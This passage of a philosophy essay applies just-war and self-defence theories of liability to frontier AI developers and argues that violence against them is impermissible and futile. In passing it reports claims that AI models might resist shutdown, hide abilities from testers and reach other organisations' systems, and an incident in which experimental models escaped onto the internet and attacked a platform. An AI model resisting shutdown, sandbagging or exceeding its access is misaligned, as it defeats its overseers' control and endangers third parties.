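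The fifth argument, which Lazar calls Risky Killing, is that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. Lazar defends it in *Risky Killing* (2017) with the example of Allie, a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version there is no sign of life, and she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that anyone is there. In another she hears a voice that could be from a television, and thinks the chance is 80 percent.

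Lazar thinks she wrongs the man more seriously when she hears the voice, though most people would say she did the same thing to him in both versions and is only more to blame in the second. By going ahead at 80 percent, she treats his life as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition, which is a grave form of disrespect. At 1 percent, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. She also makes him less secure, because she shows that she would proceed in many more situations where someone might be inside.

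Lazar applies the same reasoning to doubts about whether a victim is liable. Allie might blow up a building to stop a sniper, but kill a man who was only holding a camera. She wrongs him more if she thought there was only a 20 percent chance he was the sniper than if she was 99 percent sure. In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War*, Lazar (2015) concludes that killing innocent civilians is almost always riskier, and therefore worse, than killing innocent soldiers.

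Tadros rejects part of this. He thinks a sniper who means to murder someone cannot excuse himself by saying that he might have missed, so it does not matter whether he was a good shot. But he agrees that it matters how likely the victim was to be liable, which is the part Lazar needs for war. Parry has a more damaging example. Two gunmen are each about to shoot an innocent person. One has evidence that his target is 80 percent likely to be liable, and the other that his is only 20 percent likely. If you can stop only one of them, Risky Killing seems to imply that you should stop the gunman with the weaker evidence. Parry thinks you should toss a coin, since the victims have equal claims to your help. This suggests that a gunman's evidence affects what he may do, but not how strong a complaint his victim has.

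### What keeps the permission narrow

Lazar's view needs a limit, or any cause that seems important enough will justify killing people who have kept their rights. He relies on the weight of those rights, which Risky Killing adjusts according to the evidence about each target. In his illustration, killing an innocent person counts as 100 units of wrong if the killer was certain that the victim was innocent, and this falls steadily to 50 as the killer's confidence that the victim was liable rises to certainty. The expected wrong is this number multiplied by the chance that the target is innocent. Lazar calculates it for targets who are 50 and 10 percent likely to be liable, and the table adds two more cases on the same scale.

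| Chance that the target is liable | Expected wrong with Risky Killing | Expected wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2.6 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 37.5 | 50 |
| 25 percent | 65.6 | 75 |
| 10 percent | 85.5 | 90 |

If Risky Killing is true, a goal worth 40 units would justify killing someone who is 50 percent likely to be liable, but otherwise it would not. So the principle makes it easier to justify fighting soldiers than civilians. But on this scale it never reduces the expected wrong by more than half, which helps little if killing an innocent person is normally justified only to avert a catastrophe.

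The protection it gives civilians also depends on how many people would be killed. If soldiers are 50 percent likely to be liable and civilians 25 percent, killing two soldiers involves 75 units of expected wrong and killing one civilian 65.6. On these figures, an army that could win either way should kill the civilian. Lazar thinks the wrong rises more steeply as innocence becomes more likely, which would protect civilians better, but enough soldiers would still outweigh one civilian. Frowe reports that Benbaji objects to this because he thinks civilians' immunity should not depend on how many soldiers would die instead. Moral Distinction also does not specify how much worse it is to kill a civilian.

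A legal ban on attacking civilians could help here. Lazar thinks it may be the best rule for limiting the suffering of war, and that breaking it encourages the enemy to break it too. But he admits that these reasons do not apply when an attack on civilians would reduce overall suffering without provoking retaliation. His account therefore permits less than total war but sets no firm limit, so it does not support the view that armies must never target civilians, whatever is at stake.

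### Pacifism

The other response to the dilemma is to accept contingent pacifism. Contingent pacifists can agree with Lazar that many enemy soldiers are not liable and that nobody can tell which ones, but they deny that there is a good enough reason to kill those soldiers in any feasible war.

Lazar supplies much of the best case for this view. Most philosophers who believe in strong individual rights think that we may intentionally kill an innocent person only to prevent an unusual and severe catastrophe. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have asked how, in that case, anyone could run even a small risk of doing so to save a single life. An army runs this risk thousands of times. If 95 percent of enemy soldiers are liable, as McMahan supposed, a soldier can reasonably believe that his target is liable, but a general whose army kills 10,000 enemy soldiers can expect hundreds of them to be innocent.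 Most wars are about territory, influence or political control, and none of those is worth intentionally killing hundreds of innocent people.

Soldiers cannot avoid this conclusion by pointing out that the law lets them kill enemy combatants. Lazar argues in *The Morality and Law of War* that if a legal permission could override the moral prohibition on killing people who are not liable, the morality of war would be irrelevant. His arguments about civilians do not help either, because killing soldiers could be less wrong than killing civilians and still be too wrong to justify. Some defenders of individual rights share the pacifists' doubts. In *War and Individual Rights*, Draper (2015) doubts that going to war is ever justifiable.

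The pacifist argument against war might seem to rule out self-defence too, because a society that permits self-defence can also be sure that some innocent people will die by mistake. But those deaths result from separate decisions by people who each have good evidence about one attacker, whereas a government that goes to war is responsible for all the deaths its army causes.

A better objection is that some wars prevent catastrophes. Suppose that half of the 10,000 soldiers are innocent, and that killing one innocent person intentionally requires saving ten. The war would have to save 50,000 people, and more once we count the civilians it killed as a side effect. The genocide in Rwanda killed hundreds of thousands, so an intervention to stop it could have met that condition, but few wars over a border could. Lazar's view therefore permits some wars that contingent pacifists would forbid,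 but at this ratio it would permit very few. Pacifists can add that governments rarely know in advance how many people a war will save, and tend to overestimate the number.

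## Which builders of frontier AI each standard would make liable

No published work appears to apply Lazar's dilemma to frontier AI developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable general AI systems and the people who work for them. Any verdict about them must therefore rest on inference from what philosophers say about drivers, soldiers and civilians. It can only concern roles, such as executive, engineer, supplier or customer, because whether a particular person is liable would depend on facts nobody has about the future and about that person's beliefs.

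### The self-driving car

The nearest precedent is *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, in which Kauppinen asks whom a self-driving car should endanger when it cannot avoid a crash. He draws on McMahan but does not assume the responsibility account is true. In one of his examples, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can miss them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she must not, although hitting one person is better than hitting three, because the students' recklessness created the danger. His verdict changes if the three are marathon runners sent the wrong way by misleading signs, since they could not have known they were running into traffic.

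Kauppinen holds that a person is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if she acted voluntarily, could have known that her action created a non-negligible risk of that situation, and had a reasonable alternative. The owner of a self-driving car usually meets these conditions. Suppose he is riding in his well-kept car when it goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or fall into a ravine. He is not driving and is not to blame, but he is liable to a low degree because he chose to use the car. Kauppinen thinks the programmer should make the car put more of the risk on him, perhaps by giving him a four in five chance of being the one in danger.

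If this is right, people who merely use an AI system can share responsibility for its risks. Kauppinen also holds that whether a risk is negligible depends on how bad the harm would be, so even a tiny chance of a nuclear meltdown is not negligible.

The comparison is limited because Kauppinen treats the programmer as a neutral third party who decides between two other people, whereas frontier AI developers help to create the danger. In his cases, somebody must also suffer harm within seconds, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, and people have time to prevent it without hurting anyone. Even about cars, he is more cautious than McMahan, because he suspects that a careful driver is not liable to defensive harm at all.

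### A threat that may not exist

On McMahan's account, a careful driver becomes liable only if her car veers out of control. If he is right, liability for an AI catastrophe depends on whether one will actually happen, regardless of how likely it seems beforehand.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but still described further work as "highly desirable" in their report. The project tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so on McMahan's account the physicists threatened nobody in this way and were not liable on that ground, even if it was reckless to go ahead.

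AI developers may be in the same position. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts think there is around a 10 percent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. If so, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is contributing to an extinction, and so that no developer is liable for one, however low the bar for liability. By contrast, McMahan let just combatants presume that an unknown enemy was liable because he supposed that 95 percent of enemy combatants were. Lesser catastrophes are presumably more likely than extinction, but a general presumption that developers are liable would still need far better evidence than anyone has.

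McMahan also lists expected harm among the things that determine liability. The more natural reading of this is that the probability of harm affects what other people may reasonably believe, while the facts determine whether anyone has lost a right. One could also take it to mean that a one in ten chance of killing eight billion people counts the same as certainly killing 800 million. That is hard to square with his view that, in a case of Russian roulette, killing the woman with the revolver was objectively unjustified because the chamber was empty.

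Even if a catastrophe is coming, a different company may build the system that causes it, years from now. In that case, an engineer working on today's models would have contributed only by spreading techniques or speeding up the competition. When McMahan exempted the murderer's mother, he declined to say which causal links count, so it is unclear whether the engineer is liable on his account.

### What developers can foresee

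Burri pointed out that a careful driver would be astonished to learn that her trip to the cinema was about to kill a pedestrian, but the people who run AI companies could hardly be astonished by a disaster they have publicly warned about. Compton and Lachter's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026) reports that the chief executives of two leading developers told world leaders in September 2026 that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at one of those companies gave that estimate the same month. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes another prominent researcher who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near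 term.

Anthropic gave similar warnings to investors when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company described possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models might resist shutdown or gain access to other organisations' systems. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports its warning that models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

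Such a filing is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes, because companies about to sell shares routinely list every danger they can think of. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. But harm can be foreseeable without being likely, and a company that has warned its investors about a danger cannot later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

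Burri's own test, whether an activity comes with duties of care, gives the same answer. The leading companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, existing American law requires a developer to take reasonable care towards everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If it is negligent and someone is hurt, it may have to pay damages. This legal liability is very different from having lost the right not to be killed.

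### Disagreement, precautions and rivals

Developers can point out that experts disagree about the danger. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about whether advanced AI could escape human control at all. This gives developers a good excuse for misjudging the size of the risk, but not for ignoring it. Suppose half the experts an engineer trusts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other half put it at zero. If she has no reason to favour either half, she should put it at about 5 percent.

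*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) places the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, who should have to show that the risks are manageable. This resembles McMahan's demand that a soldier be quite certain his cause is just before he fights, and would leave developers little excuse. But Lazar's reply to McMahan applies here too. If holding back also endangers people, by delaying cures or leaving the field to someone more careless, a developer has moral reasons on both sides and needs less certainty to be excused.

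Critics of the companies often argue that insiders cannot plead ignorance. Most AI researchers have heard the arguments that their work could be disastrous, and their own chief executives acknowledge the risk, so they lack the excuse of a conscript whose government lied to him. Defenders answer that people can hear these arguments without believing them. Many employees think the danger is exaggerated, and others think their work reduces it, perhaps while admitting a sizeable chance that they are wrong. Failing to question a comfortable belief is also a very common fault. These points show that most employees do not knowingly endanger anyone, but not that they are all blameless. Arneson excuses people who make a conscientious effort to work out what they owe others, so by his standard whether an employee is blameless depends on how hard that employee has tried.

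Some developers may have a better excuse because they take precautions. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers bear some responsibility for reasonably foreseeable military uses of their systems, even uses they did not want, but that they may be absolved if they take steps to make such uses less likely. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) asks whether even a developer who installs the best available safeguards could foresee and prevent harm well enough to be culpable for it.

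Häggström doubts that current safety testing is adequate. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A deceptive model might hide some of its abilities from testers, and staff have to run a model inside the company before they can find out that it is dangerous. If he is right, testing is a weak excuse for executives who know its limits, though they are still less to blame than people who do not test at all. On McMahan's account, precautions would not remove liability, since his careful driver takes them and is still liable.

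The most common defence is that others would go ahead regardless. An article in Lawfare quotes a chief executive who had held back from AI until he decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Häggström says this reasoning helps to explain the race but does not automatically excuse it. If it did, each of the twenty people pushing the boulder in Bazargan's example could excuse himself by saying that the others would have pushed it off the cliff without him, and nobody would be responsible for the death.

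Believing that one's own company is safer than its rivals is a better defence. If the belief is true, the company may be reducing the threat, and its work might be justified. But several companies believe this about themselves. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. They cannot all be the safest, so most must be wrong, even if all are sincere. Soldiers are in a similar position when both armies believe they are defending themselves. McMahan would say that such a mistaken belief can excuse a developer without justifying what she does, and on his account an excuse does not remove liability.

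### The comparison with driving

Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who believe in rights would find it hard to oppose AGI without hypocrisy. Decker reasons that developing AGI only creates a risk that people will die, as do driving to work and talking to someone while carrying the flu, so risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself. Decker adds that anyone who argues about how much risk is too much has accepted consequentialism, the view that only the results of actions matter.

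The last step is a mistake. Someone can hold that people have a right against large risks but not against tiny ones, just as Bazargan holds that only a non-negligible risk makes a person responsible. Häggström would not object to a model with one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilisation, but he refuses to let a taxi driver try to jump an opening bridge at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car.

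The risks also differ greatly in size. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a country's careful drivers kill about five pedestrians a day. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, as many as those drivers would cause in about 44,000 years. Häggström is wary of relying on such calculations when the probabilities are minute, which 1 percent is not.

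A company also cannot defend each new model separately, the way a driver can defend each trip. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson's own figure is 2 percent. If every new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

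Driving is also more reciprocal than building frontier AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes the legal scholar George Fletcher's framework, under which people must pay for harm regardless of fault if the risk they impose on their victims is excessive compared with the risk their victims impose on them. Motorists endanger one another about equally, and most pedestrians sometimes travel by car. A subsistence farmer who has never used a computer imposes no comparable risk on AI companies.

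Even if Decker's comparison of developers to the careful driver were sound, it would exempt developers only on views that exempt the driver, such as Burri's, Quong's or Ferzan's. On McMahan's account the driver is liable, so a developer just like her would be too. Quong also relied on the driver's risk being tiny, and the two cases differ most in the size of the risk.

### Expected benefits

Decker also argues that advanced AI is worth a substantial risk of extinction because it is our only plausible way of avoiding death. Everyone now alive will die without it, so he regards extinction as merely bringing those deaths forward. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues instead that without advanced AI our technology would stagnate and we would remain exposed to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts.

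Decker's argument supports less haste than he suggests. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile on his own terms if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Some safety researchers would expect a year of careful work to do that. A murderer also only brings forward a death that would have happened eventually, and nobody accepts that as a defence.

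McMahan would add that expected benefits are not an objective justification. The pilot who bombs a military target avoids liability because the good he does actually outweighs the harm. If AI causes human extinction, its benefits will not have outweighed the harm, and people who expected them will have been mistaken, however reasonably. On Strawser's amendment to McMahan's theory, by contrast, people cannot become liable by acting permissibly given their evidence, so a reasonable expectation of great benefits would be enough to avoid liability.

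Kauppinen's view falls between these. He thinks someone who drives a heart attack victim to hospital is fully excused if her car goes out of control, because staying at home would have placed an unreasonable burden on someone else. A developer who works on a system to discover medicines might claim the same excuse. A developer who makes a general system a little more capable to keep up with competitors would find it harder to claim, since Frowe denies that the benefits of a type of activity can justify a particular instance of it.

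Consent is another question. Häggström's taxi driver at least asks his passengers before he jumps the bridge. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but that is doubtful, and nobody has asked them. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to the companies, cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The study did not cover immortality, but its results don't suggest that the public is eager to take such a risk.

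Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, however. Häggström reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that informed consent gives each person the right to opt out, so one person could stop almost any large engineering project. Häggström asks instead for a democratic decision by a well-informed electorate. If he is right, developers who proceed without such a decision commit a political wrong, but they do not lose their right to life by acting without a mandate.

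### If slight responsibility is enough

If a catastrophe really is coming and agent-responsibility is enough to make someone liable, the engineers who build the system easily meet that standard. They are responsible agents who chose the work and could foresee that it might contribute to disaster.

Many other people could also meet the conditions for liability. Chip companies know what their products are for. An investor who buys a developer's shares has been given 93 pages of warnings and hopes to profit from the risk, which matters on Tadros's view. Customers supply the revenue that pays for the next model. Perhaps a billion people use these systems, and anyone who follows the news could know that their makers consider them dangerous. McMahan excused taxpayers partly because taxes are compulsory and mostly fund worthwhile things. Subscribing to a chatbot is voluntary, so in this respect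 subscribers have a weaker defence than taxpayers. Researchers who join a company to make its models safer also meet the conditions, since their work helps the company release the models. They resemble the military lawyers whom Strawser wanted armies to treat differently from fighters.

Writers on technology have gone almost as far without discussing self-defence. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, which by default assigns full responsibility for an outcome to everyone causally relevant to it, whatever they intended. But that default can be overridden, and the theory concerns responsibility rather than the loss of rights.

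In an ordinary war, narrow proportionality might protect people who contribute very little, but it cannot protect them much when everyone's life is at stake. The table applies Bazargan's rule, which multiplies the harm by the person's degree of responsibility, to an imaginary AI system that will kill eight billion people. The other figures are also invented.

| Role | Number of people | Their combined share of the contribution | Degree of responsibility | Limit if each answers for her own share | Limit if each answers for the whole harm |
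|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 100,000 | 50 percent | 5 percent | 2,000 deaths | 400 million deaths |
| Chip worker or investor | 10 million | 40 percent | 1 percent | 3.2 deaths | 80 million deaths |
| Customer | 1 billion | 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.0008 of a death | 8 million deaths |

If each person answers only for her own share of the harm, proportionality protects the customers, but not the chip workers or the investors. The same method protected every soldier in the earlier army of 100,000 that would kill 1,000 people, because each soldier's share was a hundredth of a death. If each person answers for the whole harm, proportionality does not protect even a customer who has only asked a chatbot for recipes, because her limit is 8 million deaths and killing her would be one. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent, her limit would still be 800,000. McMahan's argument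 about the prison guards adds little protection, because a limit that depends on numbers is weakest when almost everyone would otherwise die.

The sensible conclusion is that the standard is flawed. A billion people have not lost their right to life by using a chatbot, and most people would say the same of the chip workers. On McMahan's account, the necessity condition protects all of them, including the engineers, because harming someone whom a company can easily replace would avert nothing. Lazar found this kind of protection too weak for civilians.

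### If only the culpable are liable

A high standard avoids those results. Developers do not aim to kill anyone. One might call some of them reckless, but they would still not meet Ferzan's first condition, because none of their potential victims must kill a developer to survive. Writing software does not meet her other condition either, which is knowingly making someone believe that he must kill to survive.

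Arneson's standard is less definite, because it ranks people by how much they are at fault. It would excuse most junior staff, who know little about the company's plans and have no power over them. It would also excuse an executive who has thought hard about the danger and sincerely concluded that her company makes the world safer, even though nobody has more influence over the risk. A junior employee who privately thinks the work may kill everyone, but stays for the salary, would be more at fault than she is. The person who contributes least could therefore be the first who should bear the harm, which is uncomfortable, but Arneson accepted a similar result about the man throwing snowballs.

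Quong's account, on which liability depends on whether people treat others as if they had no rights, might divide developers differently. A developer who believes that the risk is negligible resembles the careful driver and does not treat others this way. One who believes that there is a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is harder to place. She might think that other people still have their rights but that the benefits outweigh them. Her mistake would then be about how much rights weigh, not about who has them. Quong's examples do not settle whether that mistake is enough to make someone liable.

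On any of these views, liability depends on what people privately believe, which is hard for outsiders to judge. An executive might give the same warnings because she wants regulation, because she wants publicity, or because her lawyers told her to disclose every risk. Using the warnings as evidence of guilt would also punish candour. A company that studies the dangers of its models and publishes what it finds provides proof that it could foresee them, while a company that never looks can claim to have been surprised. A culpability theorist can answer that refusing to look is itself a serious fault, though it leaves less evidence.

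An intermediate standard does not help, for the same reason it did not help with soldiers. It would exempt some executives because they are sincere and make some insincere investors and suppliers liable, and nobody could tell who was liable.

Lazar's high bar for liability was a problem for McMahan because it implied that a just army could not fight, even when fighting was the only way to stop an aggressor. For AI developers, a high bar implies only that nobody may attack them. Legislators can still restrict what companies build, courts can award damages, and employees can refuse to take part, even if no developer has lost the right to life. A high bar therefore has little downside here, while a low bar, which would make a billion people liable, is even harder to accept than one that made civilians liable in war.

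## Why liability would not amount to permission to use force against AI developers

Suppose that the low bar for liability is right and an AI catastrophe is coming, so that some of the people building frontier AI are responsible enough to be liable to be killed. It would still be impermissible to attack them. On every account in this debate, force against a liable person is permissible only if nothing milder would avert the threat and the force would do some good. An attack on AI developers fails both conditions on every account. It would also endanger bystanders, and the attacker could not know whether the victim was liable. Philosophers disagree about whether a private person also needs the authority of a state.

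### Peaceful means

McMahan's pedestrian has a second or two before the car hits him and nobody to call for help. An AI catastrophe would depend on decisions that companies and governments make over months or years, and legislators, courts, voters and the companies' own staff can influence those decisions.

A court can order a company to change what it does without anyone being hurt. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when the company's experimental models got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without the necessary safeguards. The company replies that it investigated the models' behaviour thoroughly and openly, and that all the main laboratories have the same problem.

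Necessity does not always permit the means most likely to succeed, so someone who expects a catastrophe soon cannot justify force merely by arguing that courts and legislatures are too slow. McMahan thinks the owner of the vase should accept some chance of losing it to spare a barely responsible thief. Most developers are at worst barely responsible, so his account would require people to rely on law and protest even if violence were somewhat more likely to work.

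Many legal systems allow self-defence only against an imminent attack. Some philosophers think imminence matters only as evidence that nothing else will work, and others think it matters in itself. On either view, the lack of imminence counts against killing someone over a disaster that may be years away.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an unnecessary killing wrongs its victim. McMahan makes necessity part of liability, so on his view it does. If necessity is a separate condition, the killing is still forbidden, but it might not wrong the victim in particular. That would be very hard to accept about someone whose only contribution was a chatbot subscription, which is a reason to prefer McMahan's version despite the awkward case of the gunman and the parachute.

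### What one death would change

To be justified, violence would have to be more likely to work than peaceful means, and there is little reason to think that it would work at all. Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, point out that if the head of a leading laboratory decided the work was too dangerous and tried to stop it, the owners would replace him. If the laboratory closed, its researchers would join competitors, who would also buy its computer chips. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but stopping a twentieth of the world's AI research would not save a twentieth of the people whom superintelligence might kill, because it would only delay the same catastrophe slightly.

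Delay has some value, since researchers could use the time to make AI safer. But one person's death would not cause a measurable delay. Stopping every company in every country by force would amount to war and would have to meet the conditions for a just war.

An attack on AI developers could make extinction more likely, and the chance of that seems larger than the chance that it would prevent extinction. Someone might object that, with eight billion lives at stake, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs one death, but the same reasoning applies to the chance of making extinction more likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* suggests that frightened executives might hurry to finish, and that laboratories might cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise concerns as security threats. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret meetings, and China,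 which does not tolerate violence by private groups, might refuse to deal with anyone connected with the attack. The essay adds that a rise in the risk of extinction from 98 to 99 percent would be a catastrophic loss in expected value.

Some of these guesses may be wrong. A reader of the essay objected that a violent faction would try to distinguish itself from peaceful campaigners, as radical environmentalists have done, and might not damage the campaigners' reputation much. But the case against violence does not require every guess to be right, because the person who proposes to kill someone has to show that it would help, and nobody has shown that.

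Even certainty that AI is dangerous would not justify force that won't prevent the harm. A parent who knows her child has a fatal illness still has no reason to do something terrible that won't cure it.

Some philosophers think a victim may fight back even when she cannot win, for example against a much stronger rapist, because resisting him defends her dignity. This exception could not justify force against AI developers, because it concerns a person resisting her own attacker, and an engineer writing software is not attacking anybody in that way, whatever the software later does.

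### Bystanders and mistakes

An attack on developers could harm their families, neighbours and cleaners, who have done nothing to lose their rights. Harm to them must be small relative to the good achieved, and if an attack achieves nothing, any harm to them is too much. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that AI companies share data centres and cloud providers with hospitals and emergency services, so damage to those shared systems could kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

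An attack on a home can endanger people other than its target. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes an attack in April 2026 on the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre. He and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The police have not reported an arrest.

Even if an attack would harm no bystanders, the attacker would still have to know that the intended victim was liable. On McMahan's account, nobody is liable for a threat that does not exist, and even people who fear AI mostly think that a catastrophe is possible, not certain. A soldier in a just war can at least see that there is a war. Nothing an engineer does at her desk is evidence that she is about to kill someone, as charging at a person with a knife would be.

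The effect of this uncertainty depends on whether we mean evidence-relative or fact-relative permission. If a catastrophe happened, a particular developer might turn out to have been responsible enough to be liable all along. Someone who had attacked her years earlier would still have acted wrongly relative to his evidence, and also relative to the facts if killing her would not have prevented anything. If she was not liable, Lazar's Risky Killing principle implies that the more likely she was to be innocent, the more seriously he wronged her.

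The attacker's liability is much easier to establish, because he intends to kill someone and has no justification. On McMahan's account, he is liable to whatever proportionate force is needed to stop him, however sincere he is, unless he is too ill to be a responsible agent. He is liable on Quong's account because he treats his victim as if she had lost her rights, and on Ferzan's unless he has an excuse such as severe mental illness. The three accounts differ on careful drivers and deceived soldiers, but under all of them a guard may normally use force against a person who attacks an AI developer.

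### Private persons and states

Traditional just war theory holds that only a legitimate authority, usually a state, may wage war. McMahan argues that the principles of individual self-defence also govern war. If so, a state's soldiers have no basic permission to kill that private persons lack, and nobody needs a government's approval to stop a murderer. Someone who accepts his view therefore cannot object to an attack on a developer merely because the attacker was a private person.

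Institutions still matter on his view, because a person who can go to the police or a court has a less harmful way to protect himself. Lazar's comparison between soldiers and bailiffs suggests a further problem, since a stranger cannot appoint himself to collect someone else's debt. Likewise, nobody has asked a lone attacker to defend humanity, and many of the people he claims to be defending use AI every day and would be horrified by the attack.

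Campaigners for a ban also argue that force should be left to the law because people can predict lawful force and avoid it. Citizens know roughly what the rules are, and someone who pays her taxes can expect the state not to use force against her for tax evasion. Even an unjust law can have this advantage. If private individuals could use force whenever they judged that somebody was endangering the world, nobody could stay safe by obeying the rules. This argument would apply even if the attacker was right about the danger.

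Some of the same campaigners want states to enforce a treaty against superintelligence, as a last resort by destroying a prohibited data centre. Critics say this is inconsistent with condemning private violence. But a treaty could cover every country, so enforcing it might prevent a catastrophe, and the data centre's builders would have fair warning and could avoid the strike by shutting it down.

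Even a state with the authority to use force would have to meet the other conditions. The technicians and guards at the site might not be liable, so the state would need to try diplomacy first, warn people to leave, and show that killing anyone who remained was the lesser evil. Authority also seems to depend on following public rules as well as holding office, and a lone attacker does neither. Part of Parliament's case for fighting Charles I, for example, was that he was breaking laws that bound him too.

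### The attack on OpenAI's chief executive

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that nobody was injured and that state and federal prosecutors both charged him. Exame reported in late October that he had pleaded not guilty in both courts. His lawyers say he was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

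McCabe (2026) examined this attack and the one in Indianapolis in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. According to Exame, McCabe concluded that opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism but found no coordinated campaign and no link between the two attackers.

After the attack on Altman's home, some supporters of faster AI development blamed people who warn about extinction. Leading campaigners condemned the violence, as they had before the attack. They argued that violence could not stop AI, would cost them public support, and would give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. They also noticed that some of their opponents had been taunting them for not turning violent, and inferred that those opponents expected to gain from violence.

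The evidence that violence reduces support for a cause is weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest. They often cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which found that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. But those movements sought independence or regime change, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to a campaign about one technology. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Reading about nonviolent protests raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent ones lowered it by 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

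So there is good reason to think that peaceful protest wins support, but much less that violence drives it away. The experiments could not measure whether violence works by intimidating people, but intimidating one company's staff would leave its competitors free to carry on.

### If violence did work

Almost all of these arguments are about consequences. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* relies almost entirely on them because it aims to show that even someone who judges actions only by their results should reject violence. When campaigners argued this way after the attack on Altman's home, some readers were uneasy because it sounded as if murder would be acceptable if it worked. Others replied that attempted murder is plainly wrong, but that saying so is unlikely to dissuade someone already considering it.

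The arguments from failure do not depend on whether developers are liable. Even if the low bar made a billion people liable, killing one of them would prevent nothing. This is a practical advantage, because people who disagree about whether the careful driver is liable can agree that attacks on developers are wrong. But these arguments would not explain why an attack that did prevent harm was wrong.

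One explanation is that the victim has a right not to be killed, which the killer violates whatever the killing achieves. This is the only argument against violence that depends on the victim's not being liable. Anyone who thinks that only the culpable are liable can use it, but McMahan could not use it for a developer whose death really was needed to prevent a catastrophe. It doesn't settle the matter for everyone else either, because most defenders of rights allow exceptions for catastrophes, and human extinction is as large as a catastrophe can be. So anyone who says that it would be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save everyone alive holds a stricter view than Lazar or McMahan does.

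Other objections hold even if the victim is liable, because they do not rest on her rights. Bystanders still have theirs. The argument that people should be able to predict and avoid force would also apply to a successful attack, although it would be hard to claim that predictability matters more than everyone's survival.

To be justified in killing an AI developer, a person would have to know that a catastrophe was coming, that one death would prevent it and that nothing milder would. Nobody has had such knowledge about an AI company, and people who think they have it are far more likely to be mistaken, angry or ill than right. Campaigners have therefore long argued that people should refuse to kill for good ends even when their own reasoning seems to justify it. This rule could be wrong in some imaginable case, but a person who tried to make exceptions to it would be wrong far more often,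 and he could not tell from his own reasoning whether his case was a real exception.

### Whether liability would then be idle

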